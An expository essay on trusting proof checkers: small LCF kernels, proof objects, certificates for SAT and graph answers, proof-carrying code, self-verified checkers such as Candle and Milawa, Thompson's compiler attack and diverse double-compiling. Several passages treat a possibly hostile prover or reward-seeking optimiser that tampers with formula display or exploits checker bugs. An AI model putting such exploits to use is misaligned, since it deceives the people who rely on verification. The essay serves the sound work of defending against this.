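- The parent knows in advance only that someone will check its successor's actions, not that the actions will be safe. If the successor works out of reach, on a distant spacecraft for example, it has to carry a copy of the checker that it can't alter.
- Its logic is frozen. A checker for Peano arithmetic will never accept a proof of Goodstein's theorem, however clever the successors become. Adopting a stronger theory takes a decision by someone outside the system.
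- The machine can't act without a proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that no certifier can correctly judge every proposed improvement, so a sound one will turn down some good ones. For a new version of a program, that usually means keeping the old one. For a car approaching a junction at speed, doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice.

A soundness bug in the checker would also pass to every successor, and more capable successors would be more likely to find it.

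## How do small kernels and proof certificates limit what must be trusted?

Keeping one checker while the provers around it change is much easier to defend if the checker is small enough to read. Designers of proof assistants have worked towards checkers this small since the late 1960s. Some build the assistant around a kernel, a small part of the program that every proof must pass through. Others have the assistant write out the whole proof for a separate checker. Slides from the ITP School (2023), a course on proof assistants, explain both designs on the grounds that a prover becomes far more reliable if its correctness depends on only a small amount of code.

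### Edinburgh LCF

In 1972, the computer scientist Robin Milner built Stanford LCF, a proof assistant that stored every step of every proof. The proofs filled up its memory. Paulson (2022) recalls in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that the machine could address little more than one megabyte, and that dozens of researchers shared it. In the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner had the program carry out each step but store only the resulting theorems. His colleague Mike Gordon compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard, who rubs out earlier parts of a proof to make room for the rest.

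If the program throws the steps away, something else has to guarantee that they took place. Milner used an abstract data type, which is a kind of data that the rest of a program can create only by calling a fixed list of functions. In Edinburgh LCF the type is "thm", short for theorem, and the functions are the axioms and inference rules. For the small propositional system with two axiom patterns and modus ponens, the kernel would need three functions:

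- axiom1(F, G) returns the theorem F → (G → F).
- axiom2(F, G, H) returns the theorem (F → (G → H)) → ((F → G) → (F → H)).
- mp(s, t) takes two theorems. If s has the form A → B and t is A, it returns the theorem B. Otherwise it stops with an error.

Suppose a user often needs theorems of the form P → P. Outside the kernel, they can write a function identity(P) that computes

mp(mp(axiom2(P, P → P, P), axiom1(P, P → P)), axiom1(P, P)).

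This carries out the five-line proof of P → P for any statement P the user supplies. If the user mistakenly typed axiom1(P, Q) at the end, the outer mp would compare P → (Q → P) with P → (P → P), find a mismatch and stop. The compiler would reject a function that simply declares P → Q to be a theorem, because only the kernel can create a value of type thm.

Functions like identity can grow into search procedures thousands of lines long, and nobody has to check them. They may fail or waste hours, but they can only produce a theorem by calling the kernel. Gordon, Milner and Christopher Wadsworth claimed in the system's 1979 manual that this holds "whatever complex procedures are defined" (quoted in *50 years of proof assistants*, 2025).

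The guarantee depends on the programming language as well as the kernel. Pollack points out that it relies on a property of the language's definition, not just of one compiler. He thought the usual language, Standard ML, might be too complicated for anyone to establish that property. Adams lists ways a badly protected system can let in false theorems, such as by allowing someone to alter a theorem's statement after proving it or to replace a trusted component with a fake.

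Readers must also trust the code that displays theorems. A kernel works with formulas as tree-like data structures, but people read them as text on a screen. If the display code drops a "not", the reader will believe something false even if the kernel is perfect. Pollack complains that people who discuss LCF-style systems often overlook this.

### Proof objects and the de Bruijn criterion

An LCF-style system leaves a sceptic nothing to inspect afterwards, so they have to trust its kernel. The alternative, checking proofs with a separate program, goes back to AUTOMATH, which the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn had running by 1968. A proof assistant satisfies the "de Bruijn criterion" if a small independent program can check its proofs. For this, the assistant has to save a proof object, which records the proof down to the individual rules of the logic. A proof object is different from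 the proof script that a user types, which mostly tells the assistant how to search.

Someone who completely distrusts a prover can write their own checker for its proof object. They then need to trust only that checker, whatever runs it, and the logic. Pollack also recommends reading the checker's code, so that a person can understand a short program instead of an impossibly long proof. He sees this as an answer to De Millo and colleagues, because mathematicians can referee a checker, discuss it and try it on old examples, much as they do with an ordinary proof.

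Trusting a checker instead of reading the proofs only makes sense if the checker is shorter than the proofs. J Moore, one of the creators of an early prover called NQTHM, once remarked that for years the program was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so anyone who wanted to believe them would have done better to read them. That changed when Natarajan Shankar used NQTHM to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

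The drawback of proof objects is their size. If each of the 1.3 billion steps in the main text of Hales's proof took 50 bytes to record, the proof object would fill 65 gigabytes. Designers can shorten proof objects by leaving out steps that the checker can work out. For instance, a proof object might replace the steps of a long multiplication with an instruction to calculate both sides of an equation. The checker then needs code for calculating, and its users have to trust that code. Pollack also describes the opposite trade, in which the prover records the steps it found for a difficult calculation so that the checker only has to follow them.

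### Is it worth keeping the proof?

Paulson (2026) argues in *Why not just use Lean?* that proof objects are unnecessary. He helped create Isabelle, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition, and calls it "nuts" to waste tens of megabytes on proof objects when a kernel can check each step as it happens. Lean keeps them even though its logic treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so nothing later can depend on which proof it kept. Paulson considers the best evidence to be a proof text that a person can read. Kernels and independent checkers don't use this text, but Paulson notes that it can help a reader notice a wrong definition, because the steps won't follow the expected line of reasoning.

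Proofs are worth keeping because someone else can check them with different software. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, made this argument even after a failure in July 2026, when a false disproof of a famous conjecture got past both Lean's kernel and an out-of-date copy of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. He concluded, in an analysis quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that checking with a second kernel still works, because the false proof had to exploit a different bug in each program.

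Paulson's argument is convincing for someone who runs the kernel on their own work. If they later find a bug in the kernel, they can fix it and rerun their scripts. The argument is weaker when the proof comes from a stranger, because running the stranger's script means running their code. A proof object is only data, and even a checker written after the proof can read it. An LCF-style kernel can also produce a proof object by recording each rule as it applies it.

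### How small the kernels are

HOL Light, which Hales used for most of his formal proof, follows the LCF design. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* describes its kernel as about 400 lines of OCaml code. Pqnelson's notes on *HOL Light* give a count of 396 for the 2016 version, excluding comments and blank lines. A careful reader could get through the kernel in a day.

Metamath is a proof language whose checkers do little more than substitute expressions for variables. Raph Levien wrote one in about 360 lines of Python, according to Cat's Eye Technologies' *Eqthy*. The documentation for *Metamath Zero*, a related language, reports that checking Metamath's entire main library takes one to ten seconds.

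Lean's official kernel is much bigger, at about 8,000 lines of C++ according to Freer and Subramanian. This is partly because Lean's logic has built-in rules for defining new kinds of data, and because the kernel often has to calculate whether two expressions count as equal, which Paulson describes as a heavy computational burden. An expert might need weeks to read 8,000 lines well enough to spot a missing check.

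These counts are a rough guide at best, because designers can make a checker smaller by moving the work somewhere else. Metamath's checkers treat definitions as axioms, so they would accept a "definition" that contradicts what came before. As nLab explains, Metamath's users prevent this with a separate definition checker, whose rules are more complicated than the substitution rule. Anyone who trusts a Metamath theorem must either trust that second program or read the definitions. The Python version also runs on an interpreter far longer than 360 lines.

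What designers put in the kernel also matters. Pollack objected in 1997 that Isabelle's kernel contained a complicated matching procedure called higher-order unification. He wanted it outside the kernel, where a mistake could only make a proof fail.

### Certificates for ordinary algorithms

Finding an answer can also be separated from checking it in programs outside formal logic. A program can supply a proof certificate with its answer, which is data that lets a simple program confirm the answer without repeating the search. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer surveyed the idea in "Certifying Algorithms" (2011). They call an algorithm certifying if it gives a certificate with every answer.

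One of their simplest examples concerns graphs, which consist of points and edges that join pairs of points. A graph is two-colourable if we can paint every point red or blue so that each edge joins a red point to a blue one. If four points A, B, C and D are joined in a square, an algorithm that answers "yes" can supply a colouring as its certificate, with A and C red and B and D blue. The checker then confirms that each of the four edges joins points of different colours.

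If we add an edge from A to C, the algorithm should answer "no". Listing every colouring that fails would be infeasible for a large graph, so the algorithm proves its answer by supplying an odd cycle, a route along an odd number of edges that returns to its starting point. Here the route is A, B, C, A. If A is red, then B must be blue and C red, so the edge from C back to A joins two red points. This happens on any odd cycle because the colours have to alternate. The checker confirms that each step of the route is an edge, that the route returns to its start, and that the number of steps is odd.

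Every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, but the user doesn't need to know this theorem. If it were false, the algorithm would sometimes fail to find a certificate, and the user would notice. The checker relies only on the easy fact that an odd cycle rules out a two-colouring. So in this case the certificate also reduces the amount of mathematics that people have to trust.

Mehlhorn and Näher developed LEDA, a library of algorithms. An early version of its test for planar graphs (those that can be drawn without any edges crossing) contained a bug. A user sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it in which no edges crossed, which was a certificate that the program was wrong. They later had the program supply evidence for each answer. If it declares a graph planar, it gives a planar drawing, and if it declares a graph non-planar,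 it gives one of two kinds of subgraph that no planar graph can contain.

Some questions seem to have short certificates for only one answer. If three colours are allowed instead of two, a colouring still proves "yes" and is quick to check, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that proves "no" for every graph that can't be coloured, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

### Certificates for "no solution"

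The same imbalance affects SAT solvers, which are among the most widely used tools in verification. A SAT solver receives a list of clauses, each of which is a set of alternatives such as "a or not b". It looks for a way to make every clause true by setting each variable to true or false. Engineers usually describe a possible failure of their system in clauses, so "no solution" means that the failure can't happen. This is the answer they hope for and also the hard one to confirm. Take these four clauses on two variables:

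1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Each of the four possible settings breaks one clause, so there is no solution. With 1,000 variables there would be about 10³⁰¹ settings, too many for a certificate to go through. Instead, it lists new clauses, each following from the earlier ones by an easy argument, until it reaches the empty clause, which can never be true because it contains no alternatives.

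The easy argument is called unit propagation. If all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the last one has to be true. To confirm a new clause, the checker assumes that it is false and applies this rule until some clause has no alternatives left. For the four clauses above, two new ones are enough:

| New clause | Why it follows | Clauses used |
|---|---|---|
| 5. a | If a is false, clause 1 makes b true, and clause 2 then fails | 1, 2 |
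| 6. (empty) | Clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 makes b true, and clause 4 then fails | 5, 3, 4 |

In DRAT, the standard format for these certificates, the proof contains only the first column, so the checker has to work out which earlier clauses to use. Doing this quickly with millions of clauses requires complex data structures, which are prone to bugs. The newer LRAT format adds the last column, so the checker only has to look up the clauses in the order given. A separate program can convert DRAT into LRAT, and nobody has to trust the converter because the LRAT checker examines its output. LRAT checkers are simple enough that researchers have proved several of them correct.

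DRAT also lets a proof delete clauses it no longer needs, which keeps the checker's work manageable. A proof can also add some clauses that don't follow from the old ones, as long as adding them can't make a solvable problem unsolvable. For example, if swapping red and blue turns every solution of a colouring problem into another solution, a solver can use such steps to justify assuming that one particular point is red.

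### The 200-terabyte proof

Yampolskiy mentioned a 200-terabyte proof as an obstacle to verification. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced it in 2016, in DRAT format. It settled whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue without any Pythagorean triple being all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c².

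The answer is no, because it is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. A single colouring proves the first half. It takes 978 bytes, at one bit per number, and a short program can check it against every triple. The second half requires showing that all 2^7,825 colourings fail, and that proof took up about 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues split the problem into about a million cases and solved them in two days on 800 processors. They also published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone could reconstruct the full proof.

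This proof is so long that no person will ever read it, but a checker can go through it one step at a time, and checking a step doesn't require understanding the proof's overall strategy. The length adds computing time and makes random hardware faults more likely, though a random fault in a correct proof would almost always make the checker reject it.

The checker can confirm only that the clauses have no solution, not that they correctly encode the problem about Pythagorean triples. For the triple 3, 4 and 5, Heule and colleagues' program had to produce two clauses, one requiring at least one of the numbers to be red and another requiring at least one not to be. If the program had included a triple that isn't Pythagorean, the checker could have accepted a valid proof about the wrong problem. Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later used Coq to verify the translation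 into clauses as well as the proof.

In 2018 Heule published a proof about colouring whole numbers with five colours that took up two petabytes, ten times the size of the earlier one. He checked it with a program that had itself been proved correct. In 2024 he and several colleagues used Lean to verify the translation into clauses of a geometry theorem, which says that among any 30 points in the plane, with no three in a line, some six form a convex hexagon with no other point inside it. The search for the proof still relies on a fast, complicated solver that nobody has verified.

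### Trusting a solver without a certificate

A recent bug in cvc5, a widely used solver, illustrates what certificates protect against. It is an SMT solver, which extends the methods of SAT solvers to arithmetic and other kinds of data. Several tools use it to verify zero-knowledge programs, with which people can prove facts about secret data without revealing the data. These programs do their arithmetic modulo a very large prime number. As TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* explains, the company found the bug while testing its own verification tool, and reduced it to one equation:

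2w₀ + w₁ = 4.

This has solutions, such as w₀ = 2 and w₁ = 0, but cvc5 reported that it had none. The solver treated the left-hand side as a two-digit binary number, with w₀ and w₁ as the digits. Two binary digits can represent at most 3, so it ruled out a total of 4. It had not checked that w₀ and w₁ were binary digits, and the problem did not require them to be.

The developers merged the fix, which moved six lines of code, on 27 February 2026. Until then, any tool that used this part of cvc5 could have reported a flawed program as safe. TBTL writes that when a solver finds no counterexample, "you have a machine-checked proof of correctness". That is an overstatement if the solver supplies no proof, because the user then has only a large program's answer to rely on.

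The bug would have been much less dangerous if the solver had been required to justify its answer. A sensible rule for the checker would be that if each of n numbers is 0 or 1, then the binary number they form is less than 2ⁿ. To apply this rule, cvc5 would have had to prove that w₀ and w₁ were each 0 or 1. No such proof exists, so the user would have seen an error message. However, if the people who wrote the checker's rules had left out the same condition, the checker would have accepted the mistake. Certificates still help, because a short list of rules is easier to get right than a fast solver.

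Certificates also take time and effort to produce. A solver runs more slowly if it has to record its reasoning, and every new shortcut needs a justification that the checker can verify. Developers are often tempted to add the shortcut first and the justification later.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula applied the idea to programs from strangers in "Proof-Carrying Code" (1997). A computer that receives a program from the internet would like to know that it is harmless before running it. Under Necula's scheme, the supplier has to prove this, and the computer only checks the proof. Suppose that the computer holds a table with 100 entries, numbered from 0 to 99, and that the program must not read anything outside the table:

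1. The computer's owner publishes the policy: a program may read entry k only if 0 ≤ k and k < 100.
2. The supplier writes a program that receives a whole number n. If 0 ≤ n and n < 99, it reads entry n + 1. Otherwise it returns 0.
3. A tool called a verification-condition generator goes through the program and produces a statement that must be true if the program obeys the policy. Here the statement is "for every whole number n, if 0 ≤ n and n < 99, then 0 ≤ n + 1 and n + 1 < 100".
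4. The supplier proves the statement and sends the proof along with the program.
5. The computer runs its own copy of the generator on the program it has received, and checks that the proof proves the resulting statement. If it does, the computer runs the program.

Suppose an attacker intercepts the program and changes 99 to 100. The computer's generator now produces a different statement, that n + 1 < 100 whenever n < 100. This is false when n is 99, so it has no proof and the computer rejects the program. The attacker could also replace the program with a different one and supply a valid proof, but that program would obey the policy too. It might still be useless or give wrong answers, because the policy doesn't require useful or correct ones.

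The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the program, or to trust the compiler or the method of finding the proof, but does need to trust the generator. Andrew Appel pointed out in "Foundational Proof-Carrying Code" (2001) that the generator in one implementation had about 23,000 lines of C, too many for most people to read with any confidence. The scheme also relied on rules about data types that its designers had added to the logic as axioms, and a mistake in one could let a harmful program through.

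Appel's version removes the need to trust a generator or a set of rules for data types. The owner describes in ordinary logic what each machine instruction does and what counts as safe, and the supplier proves from this that the program is safe. Anyone can still use a generator or such rules, but must prove them correct. This takes much more work, nearly all of it for the supplier. In 2003 Appel and colleagues reported that the owner had to trust fewer than 2,700 lines, including the checker, the logic and the policy.

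### The one program left to trust

Small kernels and certificates stop the regress of verifiers from growing, though they don't put its endpoint beyond doubt. Without them, each new solver, compiler or AI system that offers a proof would have to be verified, and more capable provers are usually harder to verify. A prover whose proofs are checked this way can be enormous, full of bugs or hostile, because only the checker has to judge the proofs correctly. Every proof can use the same checker, which strengthens McCarthy's case for spending so much human effort on one verifier.

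A hostile prover must also have no influence over the statement to be proved or how it appears on the screen. Paulson imagines a contractor who is paid to deliver a verified operating system, cuts corners, and hides this by tampering with the display of formulas. He thinks that defending against such tricks "smacks of paranoia". The defence seems more reasonable if the contractor is an optimiser rewarded whenever the checker accepts a proof. Freer and Subramanian describe a Lean tool for this situation, called comparator. The user supplies the statement in a trusted file, which does the same job as Necula's published policy. The tool then builds the prover's work in a sandbox, where it can't interfere with anything else, and has it checked externally.

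The checker itself could still be wrong. Yampolskiy would point out that a person who reads 400 lines of code is one more fallible verifier. TBTL praised the quality of cvc5's code, yet the solver's developers missed a faulty test only a few lines above the condition it should have depended on. A short program has less room for bugs, but a hostile prover needs only one. Every proof also now depends on the same program, so a single soundness bug could undermine all of them.

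The checker also depends on a compiler and a processor, which are too complex to inspect quickly. Pollack suggests in a footnote that people might build a computer simple enough to understand completely and use it to check proofs about a more realistic one. Its builders would still have to convince everyone else that they had understood it correctly.

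## Can the checker itself be proved correct?

A careful reader can miss a bug even in a 400-line kernel, so several groups have tried to prove that a checker is sound. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, divide the task into three claims:

- The logic is sound.
- The checker's source code follows the logic.
- The compiler and other software that run the source code do so correctly.

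Gödel's second incompleteness theorem directly limits only the first claim. Proving a logic sound requires a stronger logic or an extra assumption. The other two claims are about how programs work, and a logic can in principle prove such claims about its own checker.

### HOL Light

In 2006 Harrison used HOL Light to verify a model of HOL Light's own kernel. HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), as are HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL. Harrison proved the logic sound by describing a collection of sets in which every axiom is true and every rule preserves truth.

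The difficulty is finding enough sets. HOL has a type of "individuals", and one of its axioms makes that type infinite. It also has a type for properties of individuals, another for properties of those properties, and so on. If the natural numbers represent the individuals, the next type needs the set of all sets of natural numbers, the one after that needs the set of all sets of those, and each is larger than the last. HOL can't prove that any single set is large enough to hold them all. Harrison dealt with this in two ways:

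- He added an axiom that a large enough set exists. With this axiom, HOL Light proves that ordinary HOL is consistent.
- He removed the axiom of infinity from the logic under study. A set with one member can then represent the individuals, every type is finite, and any infinite set has room for them all. Ordinary HOL Light proves this weaker logic consistent without a new axiom.

Harrison's extra axiom is provable in standard set theory, so it is a weaker assumption than the large cardinal that Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) needed for their reflection principle. *HOL in HOL* (2026) also covers the logic both with and without the axiom of infinity.

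Even with the axiom of infinity removed, the proof covers most of what worried Harrison. Almost all earlier implementation bugs in HOL systems involved renaming variables, and they led to contradictions with or without that axiom. For example, HOL allows two variables to share the name x if their types differ. A function might receive a truth value x and always return another variable x, whose type is still open. If a user then set the open type to "truth value" and neither variable was renamed, the two would become the same, and the function would return whatever it received. The kernel has to rename one of them first, and Harrison proved that his version of the procedure does this correctly.

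But his proof has gaps. He left out the rules for defining new constants and types. He also translated the kernel from OCaml into logic by hand, and *Metamath Zero* points out that nobody verified the translation. OCaml was another weakness, because at the time programs could alter a string of text after creating it. According to *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), someone could use this to edit a theorem so that it stated something they had not proved.

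### Milawa

Jared Davis designed the proof assistant Milawa so that it could verify its own extensions. It starts with a simple checker that accepts only basic steps. The level 2 checker also accepts shortcuts in propositional logic, and by level 11 Milawa accepts the powerful tactics that people use to find proofs. Before each extension, the current checker has to accept a proof that the next one is sound. According to the Milawa project's website, the final prover finds all these proofs and writes them in a format that the simple checker can check.

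Löb's theorem does not prevent the simple checker from verifying level 2. The checker only has to confirm that whatever level 2 accepts also has a proof made of basic steps, not that everything with such a proof is true.

That still leaves the simple checker and its logic, which Davis and Magnus Myreen verified in HOL4. They proved that the logic is sound and that the kernel's 1,700 lines of Lisp follow it. Existing software for running Lisp was far too large to verify, so they also built their own, Jitawa, which is 8,200 lines of x86 machine code. Finally, they proved that if a processor behaves like their model of x86 and runs this code, Milawa will never print a false theorem. They needed no extra axiom because Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL.

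The theorem allows Jitawa to stop with an error message, since it may run out of memory. A program that always stopped immediately with an error message would also satisfy the theorem, much as the toy access program met its specification by denying everyone access. Davis and Myreen therefore ran Milawa through all its extensions and confirmed that it finished without an error.

The whole project took about four person-years. Davis and Myreen found no soundness bugs, but they found two minor bugs of other kinds, including a check that accepted badly formed definitions. Both had appeared in the main text of Davis's dissertation, which many careful people had read.

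### Candle

Milawa's logic is unusual, and few people use it. Candle is a version of HOL Light with the same logic and nearly the same commands. Its developers wrote it in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and verified it in HOL4. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) report a theorem that every fact exported by the program's machine code is valid in higher-order logic.

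*A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) explains how Abrahamsson and his colleagues extended the proof from the kernel to the whole of Candle. They proved that the rest of the system, including any code a user types in, can obtain theorems only from the kernel, a guarantee that LCF-style provers usually get from the programming language's type system. They also added a fast rule for calculation to the kernel and proved the new code correct.

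Pollack complained that people forget about the code that displays theorems. Candle's correctness theorem covers part of this code, because it describes the text that the kernel sends to a special output channel. It does not cover theorems that appear elsewhere on the screen.

HOL4 and Candle implement the same logic, so the proof has to assume that a large enough universe of sets exists, as Harrison's did.

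### Rocq and Lean

Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, has a more complicated logic. Like Lean's, its kernel often has to calculate whether two expressions are equal. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) describes a checker for this logic, developed by the project now called MetaRocq. Its developers proved the checker correct and complete for their formal description of the logic.

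*Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) notes that this proof assumes normalisation, meaning that every such computation eventually ends. Without normalisation, the checker might run forever. But normalisation also implies that the logic is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem Rocq can't prove normalisation for its own full logic, though it can for weaker ones. In the 1990s, Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner used Coq to verify a complete proof assistant for a smaller logic that lacks the rules for defining new kinds of data, and they proved normalisation for that logic too.

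MetaCoq also covers the first step in translating a Coq program to machine code. Before Coq turns a program into OCaml, it erases the types and proofs, which the program doesn't need when it runs. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) reports that the argument that this step is correct existed only on paper until MetaCoq formalised it.

Lean has a less complete verification project. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) presents a checker written in Lean that can check all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Carneiro has proved parts of it correct, and the work has already exposed one soundness bug, since fixed. In an earlier version of the paper, Carneiro (2024) reported an error in his older proof that each expression has essentially one type. He still believed the claim but had to treat it as a conjecture, and the checker's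 full correctness depends on some form of it.

Lean publishes tests in which Lean4Lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted 143 of 150 valid ones. Rejecting valid proofs is inconvenient but doesn't make the checker unsound. But Carneiro derived Lean4Lean from the official kernel, so it may share some of that kernel's bugs, and these test results don't rule that out.

| Checker | Proof assistant used | Main assumption | Lowest level covered |
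|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | HOL Light | A larger set exists (or the logic has no axiom of infinity) | A hand-made model of the source code |
| Milawa | HOL4 | HOL is sound | Machine code |
| Candle | HOL4 | A large universe of sets exists | Machine code |
| MetaRocq | Rocq | Every computation ends | The checking algorithm and the erasure of types |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | Properties of Lean's types that were conjectures in 2024 | Parts of the source code |

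### Evidence from a checker that may be faulty

All these proofs rely on a proof assistant that might have a bug. *Metamath Zero* calls a prover's proof of its own correctness a kind of circular proof. An unsound checker could accept a false proof of its own soundness, so the important question is how likely this is when people give it an honest argument.

Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would happen to affect the proof of consistency. If the kernel renamed variables wrongly, for instance, an honest attempt to prove the renaming correct would normally get stuck at the faulty case. Other people could also translate his proof into Isabelle/HOL, which implements a similar logic with very different code.

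Suppose, purely for illustration, that we think a checker has a 10% chance of being unsound. If it is sound, an honest attempt to prove this will succeed. If it isn't, there is a 2% chance that a bug lets the attempt through anyway. After the attempt succeeds, the probability that the checker is unsound is

0.1 × 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9) ≈ 0.2%.

If the proof comes from someone exploiting a known bug, the 2% becomes 100%, and the probability stays at 10%. As with McCarthy's similar 1989 argument, the evidence helps rule out accidental errors but is almost worthless for ruling out deception.

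Experience mostly supports the first estimate. The attempts on Milawa and Lean both exposed errors, so these proofs don't automatically succeed when there are errors. In a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz and others, Paulson wrote that he had never seen work spoilt by a prover's soundness bug, but had often seen it spoilt by unrealistic models or incorrect axioms. Harrison told a 2006 conference that even the flakiest provers are far more reliable than most proofs by hand. But he also knew of at least one case where someone announced that a prover had solved an open problem and later traced the result to a bug.

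### Thompson's compiler

A proof about source code says nothing about the compiler that translates it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed why this matters in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". People write C compilers in C, so they need an existing compiler to build a new one. An attacker can take advantage of this:

1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source code. If the compiler recognises the source of the Unix login program, it inserts code that accepts a secret password.
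2. Anyone who reads the compiler's source would notice this, so the attacker adds another rule. If the compiler recognises its own source, it inserts both rules.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both rules from the source, which now looks innocent.
5. When someone recompiles the innocent source, the installed compiler inserts both rules into the new compiler, which will do the same to the next.

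The same attack could target a proof checker. The first rule could recognise the kernel's code for modus ponens and make the compiled version accept any step that contains a secret name. HOL Light's 400 lines would still look correct. But the rules have to recognise later versions of the compiler, so a major rewrite might defeat them.

A proof about machine code removes this particular danger. The theorems about Milawa and Candle concern specific bytes, so they would not apply if a corrupt compiler had added anything. CakeML's team compiles the CakeML compiler inside HOL4, which derives the output from the compiler's definition by logical steps, without using an earlier CakeML compiler. The tool that verifies seL4's binary provides similar protection and also covers the linker, which joins separately compiled pieces.

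The proof of CompCert, a well-known C compiler, doesn't go this far. It uses a symbolic form of the x86 instructions, and *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022) explains that a separate assembler then turns these into bytes. An attacker could also corrupt the ordinary compiler that HOL4 runs on, but would have to make HOL4 accept a false theorem about Candle's bytes, which is much harder than adding a password to a login program.

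### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler published a way to detect Thompson's attack in 2005 and developed it further in his 2009 dissertation. Suppose that we have a compiler's source code and an executable that supposedly came from it. We also need a second compiler that other people wrote. The test has three steps:

1. Compile the source with the second compiler. The result will usually differ from the suspect executable, because different compilers translate the same code differently, but it should behave as the source describes.
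2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the new executable with the suspect one, byte by byte.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the two executables should be identical, because each came from compiling the same source with a program that behaves as the source describes. If the suspect contains Thompson's rules, the new executable will differ from it, because neither the source nor the second compiler adds those rules.

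This reasoning depends on several assumptions:

- The second compiler translates this source correctly and doesn't insert the same hidden rules. It may have other bugs, or even other malicious features, if they don't affect this source.
- The compiler under test always produces the same output from the same input, so it can't add the current time, for example.
- The testers know which source, settings and earlier compiler produced the suspect executable.
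- The computer, its operating system and the program that compares the files don't interfere.

Wheeler's first test, on the Tiny C Compiler, initially produced a mismatch because of ordinary bugs, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone has attacked the compiler. He later detected a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and obtained a match for a version of GCC, a widely used C compiler. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so someone still has to read or verify the source.

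### Building from a tiny program

Programmers can also avoid relying on an old compiler. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a system for building and installing software, announced that they could build their compilers starting from hex0, a 357-byte program that a person can check by hand. Hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, ignores comments and writes the corresponding bytes.

The developers use hex0 to build a slightly better tool, which builds another, until they have a compiler for a small part of C. From there they work up to the Tiny C Compiler, then an old version of GCC, and finally a modern one. People can read the source code for every stage, so there is no large, unexplained compiler in which Thompson's rules could be hidden.

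They benefit from this only if they read the source, which is much longer than 357 bytes. The Guix build also ran on an existing Linux kernel and used a ready-made copy of the program Guile to manage the steps. An attacker who controlled either one could still interfere with the build.

### Processors and random faults

The machine code runs on a processor, which can also be verified. In the 1980s Warren Hunt and his colleagues at the company Computational Logic verified a simple microprocessor down to its logic gates, along with an assembler, compilers and a small operating system. In "Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor" (2019), Andreas Lööw and colleagues connected the CakeML compiler to Silver, a simple processor they had verified. Their method works for programs as large as compilers and proof checkers. Their theorem is about the processor's design in Verilog, a language for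 specifying circuits, and they ran that design on a configurable chip.

A proof about a circuit design does not show that a factory made the chip correctly. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described how to sabotage a circuit by changing only the impurities in some of its transistors. The visible layout stays the same, so someone who compares the chip with its design under a microscope may see nothing wrong. The sabotage is much like Thompson's attack, with a factory in place of the compiler.

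Even a well-made chip can fail at random. Harrison mentions "soft errors", in which a stray particle changes a stored bit, but notes that engineers have established ways to control them. Some faults are harder to catch. In "Cores that don't count" (2021), Google engineers reported a few processor cores per several thousand machines that sometimes gave wrong answers without warning.

Random faults are more dangerous when a hostile program is designed to exploit them. In 2003 Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel wrote a Java program that arranged its data so that a single changed bit had about a 70% chance of letting it break the language's type system. They caused the errors by heating the memory with a lamp. LCF-style kernels usually depend on a type system too, so a hostile prover running in the same program might use the same attack. The attack would be harder if the prover had to send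 a proof object to another machine for checking, and error-correcting memory also helps.

### What remains unproved for Candle

Among proof assistants for higher-order logic, Candle is the most thoroughly verified. Anyone who relies on its theorems still has to accept the following without proof:

1. **The sets exist.** The soundness proof assumes a universe of sets large enough to interpret HOL.
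2. **HOL4 checked the proof correctly.** This includes HOL4's kernel, the compiler that built it, and the machines on which the researchers ran it.
3. **The definitions are right.** If the researchers made a mistake in defining what HOL statements mean or how x86-64 processors behave, the theorem might not mean what they intended.
4. **The surrounding software works.** CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains that a function in a C file handles the special output channel, and that users can edit it to send theorems elsewhere. They need a C compiler to build Candle and Linux to run it. Linux also has to stop other programs from changing Candle's memory.
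5. **The hardware follows the model.** Candle runs on ordinary x86-64 processors, whose designs are far more complex than Silver's, and a random fault could still affect any particular run.

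## How reliable are several independent checkers?

The proof about Candle depends on HOL4 having checked it correctly. Someone worried about a bug in one checker can also give the proof to an independent checker, a second checker for the same logic that was written separately. A false proof then goes undetected only if both checkers accept it.

Suppose that each of two checkers accepts one false proof in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both accept 0.001 × 0.001 of all false proofs, or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each checker's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as an ambiguous sentence in the description of the logic that both programmers worked from. A false proof can then pass in two ways:

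- The shared cause makes both checkers accept it: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005.
- Each checker accepts it for reasons of its own: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009.

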